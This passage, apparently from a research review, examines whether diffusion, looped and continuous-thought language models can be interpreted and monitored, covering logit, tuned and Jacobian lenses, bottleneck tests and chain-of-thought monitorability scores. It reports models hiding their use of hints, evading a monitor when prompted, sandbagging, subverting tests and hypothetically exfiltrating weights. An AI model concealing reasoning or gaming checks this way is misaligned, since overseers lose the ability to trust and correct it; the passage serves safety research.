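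Hidden reasoning is affected by more than depth. Think Fast also reports an experiment that added meaningless counting tokens to the end of each prompt and again made Astra answer at once. With 500 extra tokens, Astra's score on the competition mathematics problems rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens gave the model more positions to compute at but almost no additional depth, since the formula uses only the logarithm of the text's length. Adding tokens made little difference on several other benchmarks and lowered the score on one.

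Opaque serial depth is therefore better at separating kinds of architecture than at ranking similar models. A thousand continuous thoughts multiply the depth by a thousand, which is too large a difference to be obscured by uncertainty about how to count operations. Between Astra and GPT-5.5, differences in training and general ability could matter as much as a doubling of depth. If Astra's number of loops can be changed, running it on the same questions with different numbers of loops would separate the effect of depth from those other differences. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture.

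## Turning the state between denoising steps into tokens

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is close to Gemma 4's only if people can read the vectors that pass from one denoising step to the next. The main evidence that they can comes from the logit lens, which converts a vector inside a language model into a ranked list of tokens.

### The logit lens

A transformer normally converts vectors into logits only once, by multiplying the vector from its last layer by a matrix, usually written W_U. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

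lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. The result shows which tokens the model would favor if it stopped at that layer.

A pseudonymous researcher introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first layers often produced nonsense or words that were right only in their part of speech. The middle layers usually produced a reasonable guess, which the later layers refined. For example, in a passage describing GPT-3 as "an autoregressive language model", the early guesses for what follows "an" included "enormous" and "massive".

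The lens works because each layer of a transformer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so vectors at different depths tend to stay in similar coordinates. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish. According to *U-Space* (2026), the lens assumes that all the remaining layers pass the vector on unchanged.

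The lens also assumes that the vector is on its way to becoming one particular token, which in an autoregressive model is the next token in the text. But a vector can contain other information too. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In one of the 2020 experiments, GPT-2 processed a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens readings at the end of the text showed the word only in the last few layers, even though the model must have stored it somewhere all along.

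DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors avoid most of these problems. The model produces them after its last layer, so the lens doesn't skip any layers. Each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, and a researcher can read the probabilities that the model uses as weights. These probabilities describe exactly what the model sends to the next step, but they don't show how the next step uses it, since the vector then goes through a small network and all 30 layers.

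The complete list of probabilities is also far too long to read, at roughly 67 million numbers per denoising step for a whole canvas. It is useful to a reader only if most of those numbers don't matter.

### How many candidates the model needs

Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the candidate tokens from the self-conditioning vectors, at every position and every step, and checking whether DiffusionGemma could still solve problems. In one version they kept the k most probable tokens at each position, and in the other they kept every token with probability at least p.

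They didn't delete the other tokens. They flattened them, which means that they shared the leftover probability equally among all the tokens they hadn't kept. To do this, they replaced the logit of each such token with the same constant,

c = ln(Σ exp(z_j) / n)

where the sum runs over the n flattened tokens and z_j is the original logit of token j. The tokens they kept retain exactly the probabilities they had before.

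Suppose the model gives "river" a probability of 0.74, "lake" 0.20 and "stream" 0.04, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. With p = 0.03, these three tokens keep their values, and every other token gets about 0.00000008. With k = 1, only "river" keeps its value, and the remaining 0.26 is shared equally among the other tokens. Either way, the part of the vector that comes from the flattened tokens is close to the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. It still shows their total probability, but not which were more likely.

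The researchers ran the modified model on two sets of coding problems, on competition mathematics, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DiffusionGemma could write a chain of thought in all of them. Scores tended to rise as the researchers kept more candidates, and matched the unmodified model's at k = 8 or p = 0.03. A threshold of 0.03 is quite strict, because no more than 33 tokens can each have a probability of 3%, and only one will where the model is nearly certain. Where no candidate reaches 3%, the vector loses all information about specific tokens.

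Eight may even be an overestimate. DiffusionGemma was never trained on flattened vectors, so some of the damage at lower values of k could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing candidates. Engels and colleagues mention alternatives they didn't try, such as setting the leftover probabilities to zero or replacing them with word frequencies from ordinary text.

However, the experiment leaves more than plain text, because the remaining tokens keep their exact probabilities. A model could in principle use the difference between 0.20 and 0.21 to convey something. The scores are also averages over many problems, so the full vectors could still matter on a few of them. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question. DiffusionGemma could also write out its reasoning over many canvases, so it may not have needed the vectors much on these benchmarks. A task that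 it has to solve within a single canvas would be a harder test.

### What the candidates are

The experiment shows that a few tokens per position are enough, but not that those tokens make sense to a reader. DiffusionGemma would have scored just as well if it had passed its intermediate results along as eight unrelated words, so Engels and colleagues also looked at which tokens remained.

They took 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had DiffusionGemma write up to four canvases in response to each. They turned off early stopping, so every canvas went through all 48 denoising steps. At each step and position, they collected the tokens that the k = 8 version would keep and, separately, those that the p = 0.03 version would keep. They then put each token into the first of these categories that applied:

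1. It is the token that ends up at that position in the finished text.
2. It is a token that ends up within ten positions of it.
3. It is similar to the final token at that position.
4. It is similar to a final token at a nearby position.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

Two tokens counted as similar if one was among the 50 nearest to the other in the embedding table of Gemma 4 31B, a related model. The study left out positions that contained only end-of-text padding.

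With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories even in the earliest steps. So the candidates are mostly early guesses at the final text, sometimes a few positions away from where the word ends up. Engels and colleagues had the same impression earlier, when they read individual examples and saw little reasoning in the canvas beyond drafts of the answer.

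The categories are broad, but a token drawn at random would almost never match one. A window of 21 positions, each with a final token and 50 similar ones, covers at most 1,071 tokens, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Matches on commas, line breaks and words like "the" are a bigger concern, because these tokens are likely guesses anywhere and appear in almost any window of 21 tokens. Comparing the candidates with the text of an unrelated response would show how much of the 85% comes from such matches.

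Tokens in the fifth category aren't necessarily unreadable either. In their own summary, Engels, McDougall and colleagues note that these tokens may be guesses at a different phrasing of the sentence, or intermediate results that a person could understand. They found one clear case of an intermediate result, described in a later section, in which DiffusionGemma used a digit for its calculations and then replaced it with a word before finishing. The categories measure similarity to the finished text, which is evidence of readability but not the same thing.

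### Why unlikely tokens still count

The results for k = 8 were much less tidy. Many of the tokens didn't fit any of the first four categories, and their share grew in the later denoising steps. This is probably because once the model assigns almost all the probability at a position to one token, such as "river", the other seven tokens on the list are more or less arbitrary.

These seven tokens may not be noise. The k = 8 experiment left them in the vectors, so the model's good scores don't show that it ignored them. A token with a small weight can still affect the output, because later layers can amplify a small part of a vector if they are sensitive to it. A model could therefore store information in its choice of unlikely tokens, which a reader would mistake for noise. Engels and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for the k = 8 version.

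The 3% threshold (p = 0.03) is the better test because it flattens the unlikely tokens, and DiffusionGemma did as well without whatever information they contained, at least on those benchmarks. The same threshold also gives cleaner results in the study of token categories. The argument that the vectors are readable is therefore considerably stronger for p = 0.03 than for k = 8, even though both restore the benchmark scores.

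### Repeating the experiment with a gentler sampler

Keeping fewer than eight candidates lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. A separate group of researchers repeated the experiment and found that much of the loss could be explained by looping: the truncated model often repeated the same token until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. The lower scores are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem that the model needs several alternatives at each position.

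They changed three settings of the sampler to make it more cautious:

| Setting | Standard | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, first to last step | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy bound | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With a lower entropy bound, the sampler keeps fewer tokens at each step. On the canvas described earlier, where every position has one token at 99% and another at 1%, it would keep one candidate instead of two. The higher temperature also makes the model settle on its top choice more slowly.

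With these settings the loops largely disappeared, and DiffusionGemma kept most of its accuracy even when its vectors contained only the most probable token at each position. The researchers concluded that truncation had mainly put the model in situations it hadn't seen in training, and that it didn't need the other candidates to solve these problems.

That conclusion is about what the model can do without the extra candidates, and doesn't establish what it does with them under normal conditions. The gentler sampler gives the model up to twice as many steps, so information can pass through the visible tokens more times. DiffusionGemma might ordinarily use the alternatives in its vectors to reach an answer in fewer steps. Speed is the main reason for using a diffusion model, so developers would be unlikely to adopt slower settings just to make the vectors easier to read.

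The same researchers also found a few tasks, covered in a later section, where adding or removing a lower-ranked candidate did change what the model wrote. In those cases, the vector held a mixture of recognizable alternatives, such as two phrases that could fill the same space.

### A token's name and its meaning

These experiments show which tokens the vectors contain, but the model might not use a token for its usual meaning. For example, DiffusionGemma could record that it has to carry a one in a sum by giving "lake" a probability of 5%. Because that is above the 3% threshold, the bottleneck experiment would keep "lake" and the model would still get the sum right. If the answer mentioned a river, the study of token categories might count "lake" as similar to the final text.

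Engels and colleagues concede the point. They note that ordinary chains of thought can also be unfaithful or obscure, but think that calling translated vectors "interpretable" creates an even higher risk that people will mistake deceptive or opaque reasoning for something harmless.

The "lake" example is hypothetical, and there is some reason to doubt that DiffusionGemma does anything like it. The probabilities that make up the vector also determine which token the sampler puts on the canvas. If a model put 5% on "lake" as a private signal, it would write "lake" by mistake about one time in 20 whenever the sampler kept that position's candidate. But the sampler keeps candidates mainly where the model is nearly certain, so a private signal at an uncertain position would cause far fewer mistakes.

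Engels and colleagues don't expect their result to hold for every future model. Averaging token embeddings pushes DiffusionGemma's vectors towards directions that correspond to words. A model without that step might pass on vectors that no list of tokens could describe. They also warn that extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct outcomes could make even vectors like DiffusionGemma's harder to interpret.

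### Lenses inside the layer stack

The vectors between denoising steps are a favorable case for the logit lens because the model has just finished computing its predictions. Researchers also want to know what happens inside the 30 layers of a single step, but Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from the logit lens there. They don't know why, and they suggest trying the tuned lens, or inserting the vector into a different prompt and having the model describe it.

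The tuned lens dates from 2023 and adds a correction for each layer. Researchers train a small linear map, A_ℓ, and an offset, b_ℓ, to turn a vector from layer ℓ into one that gives predictions close to the model's final output:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model, the tuned lens produced interpretable predictions before layer 21 on one sample text, and the logit lens did not. The tuned lens requires a second set of trained parameters. Its correction is trained to match the model's final output, so a sensible prediction at layer 5 may reflect patterns the correction learned in training as well as what the model has computed by then.

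A newer method, the Jacobian lens, gets its correction from the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ affects the vectors at the last layer. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

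Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. The lens multiplies a vector by J_ℓ and then applies the model's normal output step:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to Mamba models and contrasts it with both older lenses. It doesn't assume that all layers share the same coordinates, and it doesn't need a decoder trained to match the output.

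Unlike the logit lens, this lens shows which words a vector tends to make the model produce at some point, not just the next word, because its average includes later positions. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens can only show concepts that have a single token of their own, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

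The condition t′ ≥ t depends on causal attention, but on DiffusionGemma's canvas a change at one position can also affect earlier positions. The researchers who repeated the bottleneck experiment therefore computed three Jacobian lenses from Wikipedia text. One was for Gemma 4, one for DiffusionGemma with causal attention, and one for DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention. For the bidirectional lens, they averaged over the whole canvas.

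They then tried each lens on both models, using tasks with a known intermediate concept that the model has to work out but not write down. They scored each lens by the share of layers and positions at which that concept appeared among the top 20 tokens. The lenses largely transferred, so a lens computed for Gemma 4 could also detect concepts in DiffusionGemma. In a test with rhyming verse, the rhyme word appeared in both models one line before they wrote it.

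This result is compatible with the difficulties Engels and colleagues had. DiffusionGemma's middle layers may hold readable concepts in different coordinates from the last layer, in which case the Jacobian lens would still work but the logit lens would not. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, since finding a known concept among the top 20 tokens is easier than getting a sensible top token at every position.

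On some problems, the lens showed a concept in DiffusionGemma at a position before the word that triggers it. For example, a calculation might contain a number at position 12, and the lens would already show that number at position 11. If a word shows up early in an autoregressive model, the model must have predicted or planned it from the text so far, as with the rhymes. But in DiffusionGemma, the word may already be on the canvas further to the right, and the earlier position may have picked it up through attention. To tell planning from reading ahead, researchers have to check what was on the canvas at that step.

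An autoregressive model with 30 layers that writes 256 tokens produces 7,680 vectors, one for each layer and position. DiffusionGemma computes that many at every denoising step, so a researcher has about 92,000 to read for a canvas that takes 12 steps. The researcher also can't assume that vectors from different steps are alike. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that activations in masked diffusion models shift as the number of blanks changes, so they collected training data at many levels of masking. A tuned or Jacobian lens computed only from clean text might similarly work worse on an early canvas that is mostly noise.

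### LLaDA, Dream and Qwen layer by layer

Researchers have also used the logit lens on masked diffusion models, where blanks make the starting point easier to understand. In one small demonstration, LLaDA was given the words "The quick brown fox jumps" followed by eight blanks. After a single pass, its output for the first five blanks was "over the lazy dog" and a full stop. The lens showed no sign of this output until around layer 25 of 32. At layer 5, the top tokens for the blanks included "awaited" and "blockList".

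Autoregressive models such as Llama usually reach a prediction at earlier layers than LLaDA. LLaDA's prediction appeared just as late when there was only one blank to fill, so the difficulty of filling many blanks at once may not be the reason. Dream showed signs of confidence at earlier layers than LLaDA, but its correct predictions also appeared very late. These results come from a few prompts and only the first denoising step.

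LLaDA's early layers seem to do little. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5, the autoregressive family that supplied Dream's initial weights. It measured the cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after each layer, which is 1 when the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and was lowest in the last eight layers. Dream and Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and their profiles closely resembled each other.

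Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighboring tokens at the same layer. In LLaDA's early layers these were very similar, which they interpret as a sign that each position holds information about the whole text. In Dream and Qwen2.5, neighboring vectors differed substantially at every layer.

To check whether the similar layers were redundant, the researchers left some of them out and measured how much of its normal score each model kept. The table shows the average over two sets of mathematics problems and two of coding problems.

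| Layers left out | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Dream-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA lost little performance without six of its 32 layers, while the other models almost stopped working. Goel and colleagues conclude from the results for Dream's base version that diffusion training made it somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5. But the instruction-tuned version of Dream is the closer match for the Qwen2.5 model they tested, and it did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers removed.

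The early layers matter even in LLaDA. When Goel and colleagues removed eight layers without avoiding adjacent ones, LLaDA kept only 40% of its score on grade-school mathematics, compared with 94% when no two of the removed layers were adjacent. A cosine similarity of 0.95 allows a vector to turn by about 18 degrees, and several such turns can add up to a large change. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't capture how much information a vector contains.

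The plateau might help explain why the logit lens finds nothing in LLaDA's early layers. If the vector at a blank has barely changed, it should still look much like the embedding of a blank. But Dream's correct predictions also appear late, even though it has no plateau, so the plateau can't be the full explanation.

Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's pattern to diffusion training, but LLaDA was their only large model trained that way from scratch, and it also differs from Qwen2.5 in data and architecture. There is more direct evidence that a converted model keeps the structure of the original model, because Dream was initialized with Qwen2.5's weights and still has Qwen2.5's profile.

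DiffusionGemma is a converted model too, which may be why a lens computed for Gemma 4 works on it. The researchers who tested the Jacobian lenses also gave both models the same inputs and compared their activations. The activations grew less similar with depth, and the drop was fairly large by the later layers. Both the extra training and the switch to bidirectional attention contributed to it. Since the lens works despite this difference, low similarity between two models' activations is a poor guide to whether a lens will transfer, and researchers have to test the lens itself.

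## Monitoring the written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring needs only the text a model writes, whereas the logit lens and the bottleneck experiment need access to the model's internals. A second language model, or sometimes a person, reads the reasoning and looks for signs of a specified behavior, such as cheating on a test or sabotaging code. If the monitor finds any, it can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review.

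*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, argues for this method. It notes that misbehaving models often write openly about what they are doing. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and have explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Reading the reasoning can also reveal that a test is broken, or that the model has recognized that it is being tested.

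### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may be worth monitoring, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity applies to hard tasks, where a long serial calculation has to pass through the written text. Propensity applies to easier tasks, where a model tends to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. This tendency can fade with further training, but a model that needs the written reasoning can't stop producing it without failing the task.

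The tendency is already unreliable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Both models could use a hint without writing about it. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

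Necessity also applies only to harms that require extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require it, but they think those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, such as a model secretly copying its own weights elsewhere. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

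Parallel revision mainly weakens necessity. DiffusionGemma can carry results between denoising steps in its self-conditioning vectors, or in draft tokens that it later overwrites. A calculation that Gemma 4 would have to spread over several written tokens might therefore not appear in DiffusionGemma's finished canvas. Necessity still holds between canvases, because only finished text carries over. It also holds better for LLaDA, which never replaces a placed token, than for LLaDA2.1, which can replace one.

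Propensity doesn't depend as directly on the architecture. DiffusionGemma still writes a chain of thought when asked, but parallel revision makes that text weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. The model can settle on an answer near the end of a canvas and then fill in the argument that precedes it in the text, and the finished text doesn't show which was written first. The next section covers ways to recover that order from the intermediate canvases.

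A continuous-thought model loses both supports while it passes vectors instead of tokens. Monitoring it requires a tool that translates the vectors into words. A later section covers such tools.

### How to score monitorability

OpenAI researchers published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of a model's behavior from, for example, its chain of thought. A monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing or is in a form the monitor can't understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes coverage from legibility, and uses an ordinary language model to rate a chain of thought for both.

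Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. Its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it.

The tests take three forms:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and check whether the model's behavior changes with it. Researchers may add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance, or add the user's opinion to a question about who was in the wrong in a dispute. The monitor has to detect the influence from what the model writes.
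- **Process tests** use problems whose solutions all depend on one of a few known methods, such as a particular theorem in physics. The monitor has to find evidence of at least one of them in the text.
- **Outcome-property tests** use situations in which the result gives the behavior away. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have subverted them. The monitor then looks for evidence of this in the reasoning.

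The score is called g-mean². In statistics, the g-mean of a classifier is the geometric mean of its true-positive rate (TPR) and its true-negative rate (TNR), so the square is their product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 200 cases. A monitor catches 80 of the cheating cases and wrongly flags 10 of the others. Its TPR is 0.8 and its TNR is 0.9, so its g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its TNR is 0, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores about 0.25.

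Intervention tests need an adjustment because no one can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Guan and colleagues run each problem many times with and without the hint, and define the total effect as the difference in how often the behavior occurs. If a model chooses the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it, the total effect is 0.5. At least 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint are then due to the hint. The intervention version of g-mean² uses this ratio, R_effect, because a monitor shouldn't lose points for not flagging answers that the model would have given anyway.

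These estimates are sensitive to chance. The original method kept every problem with a positive estimated total effect, but if a hint does nothing, random variation will still produce a positive estimate nearly half the time. The monitor then gets a poor score for correctly finding no sign of influence.

Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 60% of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether the effect is clearly above zero, and calculating the score from the rest. This removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one reinforcement learning run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers). By that stage the model was hardly sandbagging, so there was little for a monitor to detect. Guan and colleagues now treat such results as too unreliable to report.

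### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues ran 12 of the released datasets on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, gave the monitor each model's chain of thought and answer, and found the two models similarly monitorable. This is the most direct evidence so far that a text diffusion model can be monitored through its finished text, but the test was narrower than the result suggests.

Half of the datasets produced no usable comparison. On five of the nine intervention datasets, at least one of the models reacted too little to the change in the prompt. For the only outcome-property dataset, the researchers removed the image of a chart and then asked about the chart, to see whether the model would lie about completing the task. DiffusionGemma never lied, so there were no lies to detect.

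That left three sets of science and mathematics questions with hints (one with its hint in cipher), one test of whether a user's opinion swayed the model's moral judgment, and two process tests. These tests show whether a monitor can recognize what influenced an answer or which theorem the model used, but not whether it would catch DiffusionGemma lying or sandbagging, because both datasets that tested for this were excluded.

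DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every evaluation. Guan and colleagues had found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so Engels and colleagues expect the shorter chains to lower DiffusionGemma's scores. If they are right, equal scores slightly understate how easy DiffusionGemma is to monitor compared with Gemma 4 at the same length. The researchers couldn't equalize the lengths because developers can't set how much either model reasons.

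However, correcting for length might not be right even if it were possible. DiffusionGemma may write less because it does more of the work between denoising steps. The shorter chain would then be one way the architecture affects monitoring, and adjusting for it would hide part of the effect.

The main caveat is that the responses ran over many canvases, so both models had to write down their progress, and the tests couldn't isolate what DiffusionGemma does within a canvas. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower, and note that this will matter more if future models have larger canvases. They propose new tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens.

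DiffusionGemma can generate one token at a time with the same weights, so a test of this kind could also compare its two modes on short problems. That would separate the effect of parallel revision from the effect of the extra training, which a comparison with Gemma 4 can't do.

Matching Gemma 4 is also an imperfect standard, because ordinary autoregressive models can compute without leaving a readable trace. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* by improving models' accuracy with meaningless filler tokens.

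### Giving the monitor the intermediate canvases

A monitor for DiffusionGemma could read the most probable tokens at each denoising step as well as the finished text. These tokens would show answers that the model considered and dropped, and intermediate results that vanish from the final text, as in a case that the next section describes. Engels and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model might be easier to monitor than a similar autoregressive one, whose discarded alternatives never appear in the text. No one has yet tested whether the extra information helps.

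The main drawback is the amount of text the monitor has to read. A canvas that takes 12 steps produces 12 drafts of 256 tokens, or 3,072 tokens, while the finished text has 256. Listing the top eight candidates at every position would bring the total to about 24,600. The operator would also have to extract the model's logits at every step, which rules out monitoring by anyone who receives only the final text. Engels and colleagues, who didn't build a working monitor of this kind, expect it to be considerably more expensive to run.

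They suggest shortening the input by leaving out duplicates and tokens that resemble the final ones. This should remove a lot of text, but it could also remove information a monitor needs. If DiffusionGemma first writes 9 as its answer and later changes it to 8, a filter based on similarity might well discard the 9, since the embeddings of two digits are likely to be close together. The monitor would then miss the change. A safer filter might keep every change in the top token at positions where the model had seemed confident, though it would remove less text.

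More text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline, so the result may not generalize. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have made a bad action look acceptable. The institute also warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

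Intermediate canvases would increase a monitor's coverage, and they might be less persuasive than a finished argument because they consist of fragments. But they are harder to follow, since the monitor would have to work out which fragments belong together.

### Looped models

A monitor can read a looped model's chain of thought in the usual way, but extra loops might reduce the model's need to write out its reasoning by letting it do more of that reasoning internally. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra made this question pressing, but researchers outside OpenAI can't change the number of loops in Astra to test this.

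Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, instead used Ouro, an open model family that can run with different numbers of loops. They tested versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters at four, six and eight loops. At four loops, the default, the larger version applies the equivalent of 192 layers to each token.

The researchers used eight intervention tasks, most adapted from the MonitorBench benchmark. In five, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. The other three added a condition the model should take into account. A separate language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the added information and relied on it.

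Each task also had two harder versions, which the researchers call stress tests. In one, the prompt told the model not to reveal that it was using the added information. In the other, it warned the model that an external monitor was checking for this and told it to avoid detection.

The score resembles the intervention version of g-mean². It divides the share of successful answers that the monitor flags by R_effect, with a maximum of 1:

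score = min(P(flag | hint given, answer correct) / R_effect, 1)

In the earlier example, R_effect was 0.71. If the monitor flags half of the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.70. This score can't be compared directly with g-mean² because it has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 1.

More loops made the reasoning harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks, but only in the stress tests. The table shows the smaller Ouro model's monitoring results and accuracy when it was prompted to conceal the user's guess.

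| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Accuracy, 4 loops | Accuracy, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% | 49.0% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% |

In one logic problem, the model had to match five philosophy chapters to five students. The prompt supplied the solution as the user's guess and warned about a monitor. With four loops, the model referred to the guess 22 times, and its written reasoning included the question of how to reach the answer without relying on the guess. With six loops, it referred to the guess six times and used it to check its own work. With eight loops, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

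Wang and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. The chains of thought didn't generally get shorter with more loops, and across all tasks, changes in accuracy didn't correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. But with only 32 comparisons, they couldn't rule out a modest relationship.

Chance may also have affected the scores. The researchers ran each question four times per condition and kept questions with a positive total effect. Guan and colleagues abandoned this rule even with 30 runs. If a model is right half the time and the hint makes no difference, four runs per condition will still show a positive effect about 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions with a positive effect at all three loop counts, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time in this example.

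The results support the original concern less than they first appear to. If extra loops had let Ouro do much more reasoning silently, its accuracy should have risen, but the smaller model's average accuracy under this prompt rose only from 66.7% to 67.2%. The clearest change was that it became better at following an instruction to conceal something, which threatens the model's propensity to write out its reasoning rather than the necessity of doing so. A model trained to use eight or more loops well would be a better test of whether looping reduces the need to write.

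Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige 4.2, which loops through its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the added information, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. These results suggest that looping twice has a smaller effect than the other differences between these models, but they don't show that looping is harmless, because the models also differ in training data and abilities.

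Kuhn, Westover and a third author reached a less reassuring conclusion in a September 2026 post, which Wang and colleagues cite. According to its title, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

### How architecture and training affect both supports

OpenAI studied the same problem in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published in November. The paper examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text generated by other models. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

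The researchers didn't rely on a single monitorability score. They measured two abilities that correspond roughly to necessity and propensity:

- **No-CoT capability** is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. As it rises, fewer tasks force the model to write its reasoning down.
- **CoT controllability** is how reliably a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. A model with more control would find it easier to leave something out.

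Controllability was very low until recently. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, 13 reasoning models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not comply afterwards.

Pachocki and colleagues found that no-CoT capability improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model had become better at predicting text during pretraining. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase controllability. They conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

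This would be true even if every developer kept to ordinary autoregressive models. Better text prediction is a source of silent reasoning, and developers can't avoid it by rejecting loops or diffusion because it is the main goal of pretraining. Those architectures can add to the problem.

According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capability, not to changes in its architecture. The November study suggests that these explanations are hard to separate, because an architectural change can itself make a model more capable of reasoning without writing.

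Both measures are indirect, as Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its chain of thought may not use that control to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control were no better at evading a monitor in separate tests. If so, controllability may be more useful as an early warning than as a measure of how well monitoring works now.

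There are no published figures for either ability in DiffusionGemma, and Engels and colleagues recommend testing both. They think its output might be much more controllable than the reasoning of standard models. One reason to expect this is that DiffusionGemma can replace a forbidden word on a later pass, while an autoregressive model can't change a word it has already written. The intermediate canvases would still show the forbidden word, which is another reason to save them.

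Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline through training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it avoids teaching the model to write whatever satisfies a monitor. They report that the method improved monitoring in three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed them or taught the models to mislead a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning no one had deliberately degraded.

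A similar method might strengthen a diffusion model's tendency to write down its reasoning. It couldn't restore necessity within a canvas.

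## Reconstructing the order in which an answer was formed

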